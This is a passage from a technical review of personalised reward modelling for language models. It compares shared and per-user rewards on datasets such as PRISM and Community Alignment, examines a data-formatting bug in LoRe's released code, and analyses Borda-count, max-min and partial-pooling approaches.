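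Bıyık and Sadigh's ball-tossing task served as a partial positive control for their driving task, since the same procedure found differences between the same ten people. But it tested different features, and its instructions invited people to differ. A closer control would have added simulated drivers to the driving task, some that firmly preferred the left lane and some that firmly preferred the right. The program would have missed this difference because of its lane feature, so the close agreement between the real users could not have counted as evidence that they wanted the same lane.

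## What language-model preference data show

The driving studies had about ten users each, too few to establish how much people differ. Language-model researchers have data from hundreds or thousands of people, and some datasets record who made each choice. Several studies of these data report that personal weights predict choices better than shared ones, but the study that tested this most directly found no benefit. The results depend heavily on the dataset, what the researchers compared the personal weights with, and whether the users were real.

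### Users who share a few reward directions

Even a simple reward model for text has thousands of adjustable numbers, and nobody answers enough questions to fit that many for themselves alone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, leave each user only a handful of personal numbers. The name is short for low-rank reward modelling. Imagine a table with a row for every user and a column for every possible answer, where each entry is that user's reward for that answer. If every row is a mixture of the same B rows, the table is the product of two much smaller ones:

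P = WR

R contains the B shared rows, and W contains B weights for each user.

A table of all possible answers would be impossibly wide, so LoRe calculates the shared rewards from the text instead. An existing reward model converts a prompt x and an answer y into an embedding e(x, y), which is a list of 4,096 numbers. A matrix A turns the embedding into B rewards, and the user's weights combine them:

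r_u(x, y) = w_u · A e(x, y)

Suppose there are two reward directions (B = 2), the first rewarding detail and the second brevity. One answer scores (2, 0) and another scores (0, 3). A user with weights (0.7, 0.3) rates the answers 1.4 and 0.9 and picks the first, while a user with weights (0.3, 0.7) rates them 0.6 and 2.1 and picks the second.

LoRe learns A and the training users' weights together. Each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one. For a new user, LoRe keeps A fixed and fits only the B weights, so a few answers might be enough.

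Bose and colleagues reported that a shared reward predicted 62.5% of held-out choices in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, and that LoRe predicted 71.0%. For new users, LoRe's gain over the shared reward was ten percentage points, using an average of fewer than four choices from each user. If this result were reliable, it would be strong evidence that people differ in ways that a few choices reveal.

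### Two datasets that record who chose what

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM in 2024. In this dataset, 1,500 participants from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, often on topics involving values. Because the conversations were live, participants mostly judged different answers, so an analyst can't simply check whether two people made the same choices. Their learned weights may also differ because they talked about different things.

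PRISM also has little data per person, and the amount depends on how researchers turn conversations into pairs of answers. Bose and colleagues had just under four training pairs per user, while another study, discussed below, had about 22.

Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 15,000 participants in five countries. Some participants made more than 200 choices each, so the dataset is better for studying individual differences.

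### Removing the personal terms

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, a preprint, tests both datasets. Its method, RBD, uses the same formula as LoRe but estimates the weights by partial pooling and allows them to be negative. The embeddings come from one public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers left unchanged.

The Community Alignment data were English-language choices by 200 people, sampled from those with at least 50 usable pairs. These 200 people had a median of 225 pairs each. The PRISM data covered 1,029 people, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. For Community Alignment, each model was trained with several numbers of shared directions, from 1 to 20, and the training was repeated with five random seeds.

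On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices and RBD predicted about 67.0%. When the researchers set every personal deviation to zero, they reported a change in accuracy of −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or roughly six of about 9,000 held-out choices. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the personal terms helped or hurt, but the effect is so small that this hardly matters. The ± figure describes variation between repeated fits and doesn't show how much the result would vary with a different sample of 200 people.

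The whole three-point improvement over the pretrained model therefore came from the shared direction. Comparing the personalised model only with the pretrained one would have made those three points look like a benefit of personalisation.

The researchers found no benefit from personal deviations at any penalty strength from 0 to 16. With no penalty, the change was −0.0012 ± 0.0024. The deviations might still have been too small to help, because training stopped once performance on a separate validation set levelled off, which can limit their size even without a penalty. A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation on Community Alignment, since neither the 141 users with at least 200 pairs nor the 37 with at least 250 showed a benefit.

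In the study's other-user test, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other person's direction did, on either dataset.

Adapting to new people didn't help either. The researchers fitted the shared part on 140 of the Community Alignment users, then learned personal deviations for the other 60 from varying numbers of choices:

| Choices from each new user | Accuracy with shared weights | Accuracy after adapting |
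|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The losses at 5 and 10 choices are about as large as the variation between the three runs, so they are only weak evidence that adapting does harm. But the runs show no sign of the ten-point gain that Bose and colleagues reported for new users on PRISM.

Another check shows that comparing weights can overstate disagreement. The researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.37, which by the θ/π formula would mean disagreement on 38% of pairs. But the rewards they gave to held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, which implies disagreement on about 12% of pairs if the reward differences are normally distributed. The two directions also predicted the second half's choices about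 equally well, with accuracies of 67.0% and 67.2%.

This is good evidence that the population average is stable, but little evidence of how much individuals differ. Two large groups can have nearly identical averages even when their members differ a great deal, as with the ratings of faces.

### What the result on personal terms leaves open

RBD found the differences that its researchers had planted, both among invented users and along a single direction in PRISM. When the planted difference in PRISM was weakest, with about 15 pairs per user, personal weights predicted 88% of the choices and shared weights predicted 57%.

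However, the planted difference was very strong, at half the median length of the real differences between embeddings. If those real differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, their typical size along any one direction would be 1/√4096, or 1/64, of their length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times larger than that. Real embeddings are not spread so evenly, so the true ratio is probably smaller, but the next strength the researchers tested was eight times larger still. The controls therefore don't show how weak a real preference RBD could detect.

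In both controls, the users also differed along directions that the embeddings already contained. In PRISM, the researchers added the signal directly to the embedding differences. For the invented users, they calculated each choice from the embeddings of the answers, so a user's true direction predicted every choice correctly. These controls test whether there is enough data and whether the fitting works, but not whether the embeddings capture what real people disagree about.

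Skywork's features may not capture every quality that users care about. Skywork is a reward model trained on pooled comparisons to give each answer the same score for every user. This training favours qualities that usually distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. It does little to make the model represent a quality that is equally common in both, even if users feel strongly about it. Similarly, a shared driving feature would not capture being ahead of the other car.

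On the other hand, the reward model started as a general language model, and its embeddings clearly still encode many qualities of style. The researchers estimated directions for qualities such as confidence, creativity and formatting from example texts. For each quality, the directions estimated from separate halves of the examples had a cosine similarity between 0.85 and 0.99. If some users strongly liked heavy formatting and others disliked it, RBD should have been able to represent that difference. The doubt applies more to subtler disagreements, such as whether an answer treats a religious question respectfully.

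Noise in people's choices further reduces the benefit that personal weights can have. If the reward differences and the noise are normally distributed, a reward predicts choices with

accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between its predicted reward differences and everything that drives the choices, including noise. The shared reward's 67% on Community Alignment corresponds to a ρ of 0.51. Suppose a typical user's true reward has a correlation of 0.9 with the shared one. Knowing that user's weights perfectly would raise ρ to 0.51/0.9, or 0.57, and accuracy to 69%. The user and the shared reward would favour different answers on 14% of pairs, yet personalisation could gain only about two points.

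By the same calculation, a gain of only 0.2 points would mean a correlation of about 0.99 if the researchers had known everyone's weights perfectly. They estimated the weights from noisy choices, so the real correlation could be lower. The Community Alignment result is good evidence against large differences along the main directions of these embeddings, but much weaker evidence against moderate ones. The PRISM result is weaker still because it is based on so few choices per person.

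### The formatting error in LoRe's released code

RBD also ran LoRe, using the code that Bose and colleagues had released, and found an error in how that code prepared the PRISM data. The code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer appeared inside brackets and quotation marks in the text given to the reward model. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer by its lack of brackets, in the held-out data as well as the training data.

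With the error, LoRe's accuracy was about 98%. After the researchers formatted both answers in the same way, it fell to about 59%, the same as the pretrained reward model's. They also removed 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because these had no rejected answer, and fixed an unrelated mistake in the optional penalty that keeps LoRe's directions close to the pretrained reward. The code had loaded part of an internal layer instead of that reward.

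*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* cites private correspondence with the LoRe researchers as indicating that the preprocessing bug affected their published accuracies. This account is second-hand and doesn't fully explain the published table, where LoRe's accuracy was 71.0%, not 98%. The brackets marked rejected answers for every user, so they should have helped a shared reward as much as a personalised one, but the shared reward scored only 62.5%. The bug is a good reason not to rely on the PRISM figures, but it doesn't by itself explain the 8.5-point gap.

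Even with correct data, LoRe did badly on Community Alignment. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, three points below the pretrained model, because it had mostly memorised its training data. With a single shared direction, which limits memorisation, it nearly matched the pretrained model. LoRe's poor result is therefore partly due to overfitting, and on its own would be weak evidence that users agree.

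### The same datasets in other studies

Other researchers have tested LoRe and competing methods on PRISM and on TL;DR, a dataset in which workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces VRF, which, like LoRe, gives each user non-negative weights on shared rewards. But VRF represents each user as a probability distribution, which is wide when the user has made few or inconsistent choices. The weights depend on how close this distribution is to several learned reference distributions, one per shared reward. During training, VRF gives less influence to pairs on which the shared rewards conflict for that user.

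Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compare LoRe and several other personalised methods, including two called PAL and PReF, with shared rewards. The three studies that report LoRe on both datasets give these accuracies:

| Dataset | Study | Shared reward | LoRe | Best personalised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% (LoRe) |
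| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% (VRF) |
| PRISM | Rezk and colleagues | 77.9% | 66.0% | 74.3% (PReF) |
| TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 63.7% | 66.5% | 66.5% (LoRe) |
| TL;DR | Lee and colleagues | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% (VRF) |
| TL;DR | Rezk and colleagues | 73.7% | 82.6% | 87.0% (PAL) |

The first and second studies used 150 training choices per known TL;DR user. Their figures average over known and new users, while Rezk and colleagues report figures for new users only.

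LoRe beats the shared reward on PRISM only in its own paper, and the RBD study did not reproduce that result. On TL;DR, LoRe beats the shared reward in all three studies. One plausible reason is that TL;DR has more data per person. Its workers did the same task repeatedly, and Bose and colleagues drew their training samples from about 4,000 labelled pairs for each worker. PRISM participants held only a few conversations each, on different subjects.

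However, the gains on TL;DR shrank with more data, even though more choices per user should make personal weights more accurate and increase their advantage. When Bose and colleagues raised the number of choices per known user from 100 to 150, LoRe's advantage over the shared reward fell from 5.6 points to 2.8. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it fell from 1.8 to 0.8. The shared reward gained more from the extra data than LoRe did, so part of the original gap probably reflected how well each method worked with a small dataset rather than individual differences.

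Rezk and colleagues may have found much larger gains on TL;DR because they tested simpler preferences. They describe these as binary preferences about style, and every method in the table scores far higher on them than in the other two studies. Their shared reward also scores at least 15 points higher on PRISM than the other shared rewards tested on that dataset. That could be because the pairs are easier, or because the data contain an unnoticed clue, like the brackets in LoRe's code.

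Even within one study, the choice of shared reward can determine whether personalisation seems to help. Rezk and colleagues tested a second shared reward on PRISM that averaged its score over every token, or piece of a word, instead of calculating it from the last one. It predicted 62.1% of choices, nearly 16 points fewer than the first. Five of their seven personalised methods beat this second version, but none beat the first. However, PReF was less than four points behind the first, and the results of both varied by 2 to 4 points between runs.

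### Whether small gains come from knowing the user

VRF's 1.7-point gain on PRISM is small but could reflect substantial differences in taste. If all of the gain came from knowing users' preferences, then by the formula above, users' true rewards would have a correlation of about 0.86 or less with the shared reward.

However, the gain may not come from knowing the user. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's special training rule with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, which is lower than the shared reward's. The model still had personal weights, so those weights alone didn't produce the improvement. VRF's lead over the next-best personalised method was also largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one choice by the user to learn from, which reveals very little about a person.

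Lee and colleagues attribute the result with one choice to patterns that the shared rewards have learned from the whole population. They may well be right, but the gain would then come partly from a better shared model. Testing a version of VRF that gave everyone the same weights but was otherwise unchanged would show how much the personal weights contribute. The reported ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, do not include this test. Predicting users' choices with one another's weights would also show how much the personal weights matter.

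In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) claim to find differences between annotator groups in the TL;DR data with a simpler method. They learned an embedding for each of 21 workers, split the workers into two groups by these embeddings and trained a reward model for each group. The shared model predicted 52.1% of choices, and the group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

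These figures are barely better than guessing, and the study doesn't give their uncertainty. The comparison also seems uneven, because the shared reward's score covers all 21 workers while each group reward was meant for one group. If one group's choices were easier to predict, any reward would do better on that group. For a fair comparison, Shashidhar and colleagues would have needed to score the shared reward on each group separately and repeat the analysis with randomly chosen groups.

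The study's similarities between individual workers are no stronger as evidence. With embeddings of eight numbers, it highlights a pair of workers with a similarity of 0.80. But 21 workers form 210 pairs, and among that many pairs of random eight-number vectors, about one would have a cosine of 0.80 or more. With embeddings twice as long, the pairs listed as most similar were different. The paper describes the study as preliminary, and the results are compatible with no stable differences between workers.

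### Users whose tastes researchers constructed

The clearest gains from personalisation come from simulated users. Bose et al. and Lee et al. both used PersonalLLM, a dataset with eight answers to each prompt, each scored by ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's preferences are based on a mixture of these ten models. In the most diverse version, each user's preferences closely follow one model's scores.

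Even for these users, a shared reward predicted 86% of choices in Bose and colleagues' tests and 90% in Lee and colleagues', so the ten reward models evidently agree on a lot. The pairs also make agreement more likely, because they contrast the answer that a user rates highest with the one they rate lowest. This makes shared taste look stronger, as it does with faces at the extremes of attractiveness.

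LoRe reached 94% in its own paper, seven points above the shared reward. In Lee and colleagues' tests, which used a different base model, it reached only 89%, slightly below the shared reward. VRF beat the shared reward by 4.9 points for the most diverse users and by 1.9 points for the most similar ones. Its advantage therefore grew with the differences between users that the researchers had built in, as expected of a positive control.

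Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) constructed much sharper conflicts in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*. They simulated 40 users in four equal groups, which differed in whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level answers and humorous or serious ones. A single reward trained on everyone's choices was right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing, while separate rewards for the four groups were right 92.2% of the time.

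The simulations also show that the shared reward used as a starting point affects whether personalisation appears to work. Kim and colleagues trained a second shared reward by having users' devices train separate copies on their own data and a server average them. It began at 50.4%, as bad as the pooled one. They then trained each shared reward for ten more steps on each user's own choices. The pooled reward improved to only 52.2%, while the averaged one rose to 93.5%, even though both learned from the same users. Kim and colleagues suggest that averaging cancels out the groups' opposite preferences but preserves features that distinguish the two kinds of answer.

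A researcher who tried only the pooled reward would have found strongly opposed users almost impossible to tell apart after ten steps of personal training. The same problem could affect RBD, because its embeddings also come from a model trained on pooled comparisons. However, RBD keeps the embeddings fixed and trains new directions on top of them, and real annotators are unlikely to disagree as evenly as Kim and colleagues' four groups. It is still worth repeating the RBD analysis with embeddings from a model that has had no preference training.

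*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses real people's questions and constructed answers. The source data include a rubric for each question, listing what that user wanted from a reply. For 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that avoided it. Reward models then had to pick the answer that followed the rubric. None scored above 76% in any domain, and Gemini-3-Flash itself did best, with 72% to 76%.

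These scores don't show how much people differ. By default, the reward models received the question and the answers but no information about the user, so they had to infer what that user wanted. Each user also had only one question, so a rubric may describe what they needed for that question rather than a stable preference. No second user saw the same pair of answers, so we don't know how often another person would have preferred the rejected one.

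The pairs differ in general quality as well as in personal taste, which Ma and colleagues meant to isolate. Human raters gave the chosen answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for following the rubric and the rejected ones about 1.5. They also rated the chosen answers 0.27 to 0.67 points higher on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model can therefore do better than guessing by picking the generally better answer, without any information about the user.

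The benchmark and RBD's result are compatible. A user may want things from a particular answer that a model can't guess without being told, even if the user's weights don't differ consistently from other users' across many questions.

### From better predictions to better answers

Some methods personalise by writing a description of the user instead of fitting weights. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that has a language model explain a person's past choices, turns the explanations into a short persona and gives the persona to a second model, the judge, which evaluates new answers. This improved accuracy by 4.4% on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. But in a test in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), where the judge had to choose the best of 64 candidate texts for each user, the judge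 with the persona chose almost at random and did no better than a generic judge without it.

Fitted rewards have a similar problem. Rezk and colleagues used them to guide a language model's writing. At each step, the program scores the possible next tokens by adding a multiple of the user's reward to the model's own log-probability. A reward's accuracy in predicting users' choices was a poor predictor of how accurately the guided model ranked the same pairs of answers. On TL;DR, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.08 to 0.31. LoRe did well on both, at about 82%. But a simple method that trained a small network for each user predicted 77% of choices on its own, while the model it guided ranked only 50% to 55% of pairs correctly, fewer than the unguided model.

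Rezk and colleagues also tested whether the guided model wrote what users would write, using researchers' own titles for their papers. Rewards whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to nearly identical titles. With a 7-billion-parameter model, putting examples of the user's earlier choices in the prompt beat any personalised reward by about 3 points on a measure of shared words. Those examples came from papers similar to the one that needed a title, so they may have helped by supplying the topic's vocabulary, just as most of the benefit of a reader's news history came from its topics.

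## When one shared reward is enough

On the Community Alignment data, people's own weights predicted their choices no better than shared weights did. A developer who sees a result like that may want to fit one reward and stop collecting data about individuals. The case for doing so rests on five premises:

1. Different users' learned weights agree.
2. The agreement comes from what the users want and not from the method.
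3. The features include what people care about.
4. The users in the study resemble the people who will use the system later.
5. The differences that remain cost users little.

If all five conditions hold, one shared reward is enough. In the driving studies, most users' weights agreed, most clearly on speed and collisions. However, none of those studies ran the full set of checks that could show the agreement was real, such as a positive control and the other-user test. Katz and colleagues' learned feature suggests that the usual hand-coded features left something out.

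The last two premises need separate evidence, because measuring agreement within a sample provides no information about people outside it or about how much a small difference matters to the person who has it.

### Users who were not in the study

Suppose 10% of drivers want something quite different from everyone else. A random sample of ten drivers has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of them. Even if all ten participants agree, up to 26% of the population could be of another type, at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A study needs 29 people to bring the chance of missing a 10% type below 5%, and 299 people for a 1% type.

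These figures are optimistic because they assume that one unusual participant is enough to reveal a type. In Bıyık and Sadigh's study, one driver's weights on collisions stood out, but that driver had misread the screen. Researchers need at least two or three people with the same unusual weights to tell a type from an individual's mistakes. If a type makes up 10% of users, a sample of ten will include two or more of them only about a quarter of the time.

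The calculation also assumes random sampling, and a larger sample from the wrong population doesn't help. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most customers and much worse for the students who need the money.

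A shared reward can also change which users remain in the data. If people whose tastes it doesn't reflect stop using the product, later data will come from the satisfied majority and will show even closer agreement.

### Average loss and worst loss

The Pell Grant example is also relevant to the last premise, because whether the remaining differences cause only small losses depends on whose losses one counts. In a group of ten users, for example, eight might slightly prefer behaviour X to behaviour Y, by 0.1 points of reward, while the other two strongly prefer Y, by 1 point.

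| Behaviour for everyone | Regret of each of the eight | Regret of each of the two | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

Y is better by 0.12 points on average and much better for the worst-off user. But if nobody makes mistakes, 80% of the choices favour X. A shared logistic model fits that share by scoring X higher than Y by ln 4, or about 1.4 points, because it converts the share of people who choose X into a measure of how much better X is.

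Random errors in people's choices would improve the result. If all ten users follow the logistic choice model with β = 1, the eight pick X only 52.5% of the time, because their preference is weak, and the two pick it 27% of the time. Overall, X gets about 47% of the choices, and the shared model puts Y ahead by roughly 0.1, close to the true average. With β above about 5, people choose consistently enough that the shared model puts X ahead again. Consistent answers help when estimating one person's weights, but in a pooled fit they can hide how strongly people feel.

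The claim that Y is better on average assumes that one point of reward means the same to every user. Skalse and colleagues instead divide each user's regret by that user's own range. If X and Y are the only options, everyone who gets the wrong behaviour then loses 100%, so the average loss is 20% for X and 80% for Y. Protecting users with strong preferences therefore requires evidence of strength that is comparable between people, such as what they would pay or give up.

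### What a shared reward maximises

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a single reward model learns from people who disagree. They call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", and the identity of the person choosing is one example. Their main theorem says that the learned reward ranks options by their Borda count, the score from a well-known voting rule. For an option a, it is the average chance that a beats another option b:

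BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Here A is the set of options and |A| is their number. The result holds because, at the logistic model's best fit, each option's average predicted win rate against its opponents matches the observed one, apart from a small correction that leaves the order unchanged. Options with higher learned rewards have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by learned reward gives the same order as ranking by observed average win rate. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the model is flexible enough to give every option any score.

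With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so X wins among the ten users. With more options, the result for X and Y depends on what else people compared. Suppose the study includes four more behaviours, which the eight users rank below Y and the two users rank between Y and X. X still beats every other option 80% of the time. Y beats X only 20% of the time but always beats the other four, so its average is 84%, and the shared reward now puts Y first even though nobody's preference between X and Y has changed. With only two more such behaviours, Y's average would be 73% and X would stay ahead.

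Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned reward can rank two options in the wrong order even if, for every pair, most people choose the option with the higher average utility. More generally, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. In the ten-user case with error-free choices, the two users would give the same answers if they preferred Y by 0.01 instead of 1.

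Pooling users works if each option's utilities vary around their average in the same way, independently of the other options. Under mild further conditions, the shared reward then orders options by average utility. Ordinary differences in taste may roughly meet this requirement. Advice about the Pell Grant does not, because opinions of it differ far more than opinions of most other advice, and a particular group's opinions lean in one direction.

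An option's Borda count is equivalent to its percentile in each user's ranking of the options, averaged over users. A user who strongly prefers an option therefore adds no more to its score than one who narrowly ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since a system that gives full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study distortion, which is how much average utility an alignment method can lose in the worst case because it learns only from comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has the best possible guarantee. It trains a model towards a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a worse guarantee, and none at all if the comparison pairs are not independent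 draws from one distribution.

Even an optimal guarantee is limited. With error-free choices, NLHF would also give the ten users X, because X wins 80% of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a little additional information could improve on this limit. Wilde and colleagues' driving experiment used sliders to record how strongly someone preferred one drive to another. Information of this kind might help, provided that people use the slider in the same way.

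Distortion is based on average utility, so a method can score well on it and still serve a small group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) covers guarantees for groups.

### Protecting the worst-off users

A single system can also aim directly at the worst-off group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward. They propose learning several reward functions, r₁ to r_K, and training one model, π, to make the lowest expected reward as high as possible:

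max over π of min over k of E_π[r_k]

This approach keeps one system for everyone but replaces the single reward behind it. Suppose each of the ten users gives their preferred behaviour a score of 0. The eight who prefer X score Y at −0.1, and the two who prefer Y score X at −1. A system that can vary its behaviour will then show X one time in eleven and Y otherwise. Both groups have an expected loss of 0.09, slightly more than the average loss of 0.08 from always choosing Y.

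The max-min rule ignores how many people are in each group. If the strong preference for Y belonged to one user in a thousand, the system would still show Y ten times out of eleven. The rule is also sensitive to errors in the group rewards, because the group that appears worst off may be the one with the worst estimate. *MPO* (2025) reports that the rule, which it describes as putting the worst-performing reward first, has notable practical limitations.

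Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of scores instead of one and doesn't need to know who made which choice. They tested it on a public dataset of paired chatbot answers, half compared for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model had no labels showing which standard applied to each comparison. In one version of the method, r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain, was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value showed that the combined data mixed two standards.

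Developers can look for a low r² as a warning sign even in anonymous data. It can't show that people have different tastes, because random errors also count as hidden context. The absolute values also mean little, since a second version of the method gave 0.63 for the same helpfulness data.

A system can also use the range of scores to choose cautiously, by ranking each answer by the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. With the second version of their method, the share was 32% when they used average scores and 13% when they used the low end. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66% either way, two points below the ordinary reward's. This experiment concerned two instructions to annotators,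 not two groups of users, but the same rule would steer a system away from behaviour that some users strongly dislike.

### How many answers a personal weight needs

Even if people differ, fitting each person's weights may work less well than using shared weights, because personal estimates are noisy. The earlier model of one weight shows when this happens. As before, τ² is the variance of people's true weights, σ² is the noise in a single answer, and n is the number of answers per person.

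An estimate from one person's answers alone has an expected squared error of

personal: σ²/n

Using the population average w̄ for everyone removes this noise but ignores how people differ, so the error is

shared: about τ²

It is slightly more than τ² because estimating the average from the study's N users adds about (τ² + σ²/n)/N.

Partial pooling moves from w̄ towards the personal estimate by a fraction B. The noise then contributes B²σ²/n to the error, and the part of the person's deviation that the estimate leaves out contributes (1 − B)²τ². The sum is smallest when B = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), which gives

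partially pooled: σ²τ²/(σ² + nτ²)

This is always smaller than both σ²/n and τ². With the earlier values of σ² = 4 and τ² = 0.04, the errors are:

| Answers per person | Personal | Shared | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

Personal and shared weights break even at n = σ²/τ², which is 100 answers from each user. The more alike people are, the more answers this takes. If τ² were 0.01, it would take 400. Many users will never give that many. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, for example, had fewer than six conversations each on average. A shared reward can therefore be the better of the two even when people differ.

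If the modeller knows τ², partial pooling achieves the errors in the table and should make the choice between shared and personalised models unnecessary. But a ten-person study like the one in the earlier example could estimate τ² at 0.11 when the true value is 0.04. With 25 answers per person, B would then be 0.41 instead of 0.2, and the error would be 0.041, slightly worse than ignoring individual differences. With few users and few answers, the modeller should therefore favour a stronger penalty on personal deviations.

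Errors in the weights matter only through their effect on the car's behaviour. Suppose there are four features, the average weight vector has length 1, and the feature values that the car can reach fill a ball of radius 1. Under the shared reward, the average user then loses about 3% of the range between their best and worst outcomes. Partial pooling with 100 answers from each user cuts this loss to about 1.5%, but many people would not answer 100 questions for that improvement. The losses are uneven, though, and about one user in ten loses more than 6% under the shared reward. The developer could find most of these users with a short set of questions and offer the longer set only to them.

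### Grouping users

A developer can fit a reward for each of a few groups of users, as a middle option between one reward for everyone and one for each person. Shashidhar and colleagues present this as a compromise, because a separate model for every user would be impractical and a single model would not be optimal. The algorithm they describe learns the group rewards and the membership together, assigning each user to the group whose reward makes their recorded choices most probable and fitting each group's reward to its members' choices. Chakraborty and colleagues also put each person in a single group, using a version of expectation-maximisation that alternates between these two steps.

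Placing someone in a group takes far fewer answers than estimating their weights. The two groups of drivers described earlier have weights of 1 and −1 on being ahead of the other car. If two drives differ by one unit on that feature alone, each driver picks the one that suits them 73% of the time. After 11 such questions, the majority of a driver's answers identifies the right group about 95% of the time. An estimate of the driver's weight from the same 11 answers would have a typical error of over 0.6 (a noise variance of more than 0.36).

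Giving each group of users its own reward can reduce error even if people don't fall into distinct types. Suppose users' weights follow a single bell curve, and the developer splits users at the middle using a noisy estimate of each person's weight. Two groups then achieve 2/π, or about 64%, of the reduction in error that partial pooling would. With 100 answers per person, the error falls from 0.040 with a shared reward to 0.027 with two groups, compared with 0.020 for partial pooling. Better predictions from group rewards therefore don't prove that distinct types exist. To show that, researchers would have to find that people's weights cluster around separate centres, with few people in between.

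When the reward has several weights, two groups capture less of how users differ, because they can split users along only one direction. Reward factorisation, used by LoRe and VRF, is more flexible because it gives each user a mixture of several shared rewards. Assigning users to groups is the special case where each user has a weight of 1 on one shared reward and 0 on the others.

Grouping doesn't solve the problem of rare types. A type missing from the sample gets no group, and a type with only one member gets a reward fitted to one person's answers.

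### Whether learning the features requires users who differ

With factorised rewards, the system has to learn both the shared features and the personal weights from the same choices. If users hardly differ, their choices may not contain enough information to learn the features well. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses this problem theoretically, partly to explain why some studies find a benefit from personalisation and others don't.

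As in LoRe, user i's reward for an answer a to a prompt x is λ_i·φ(x, a), where the features φ are shared across users and the weights λ_i are personal. Users arrive one at a time. The system shows each user a few answers, records which one they choose, and refits both φ and the weights. Kang measures regret on the system's top-ranked answer.

Kang claims that the growth of total regret depends on how diverse the users are. If the users' weight vectors span the directions in which an error in the features could change some user's best answer, the system eventually stops making mistakes, so total regret stays below a fixed limit. Otherwise, for every learner in a broad class, worst-case total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

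To see how the condition works, let g be the error in the learned features for some answer. User i's reward is then off by λ_i·g, and the average squared error over users is

gᵀGg, where G = E[λλᵀ]

Suppose there are two features, general quality and a second one that users may like or dislike, and the error is only in the second, so g = (0, 1). If half the users have weights of (1, 1) and half have (1, −1), the average squared error is 1, which their choices will reveal. If the weights are instead (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the average squared error is 0.01, and detecting it takes far more data. If everyone has weights of (1, 0), the average is zero, and no amount of data will reveal the error.

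But in the last case the error also does no harm, because nobody gives the second feature any weight. The condition covers only errors that can change a current user's best answer, so agreement alone doesn't violate it. A system that serves only users who agree can do without the second feature.

This becomes a problem when a new user cares about that feature. A few answers might be enough to estimate two weights, but the system would attach the second weight to a feature it had never properly learned. Kang's theorems don't cover this person because they assume a fixed, finite set of users. Early agreement can thus make later personalisation harder. If developers recruited some users with unusual tastes at the start, the system could better learn features that it can't learn from the majority's choices.

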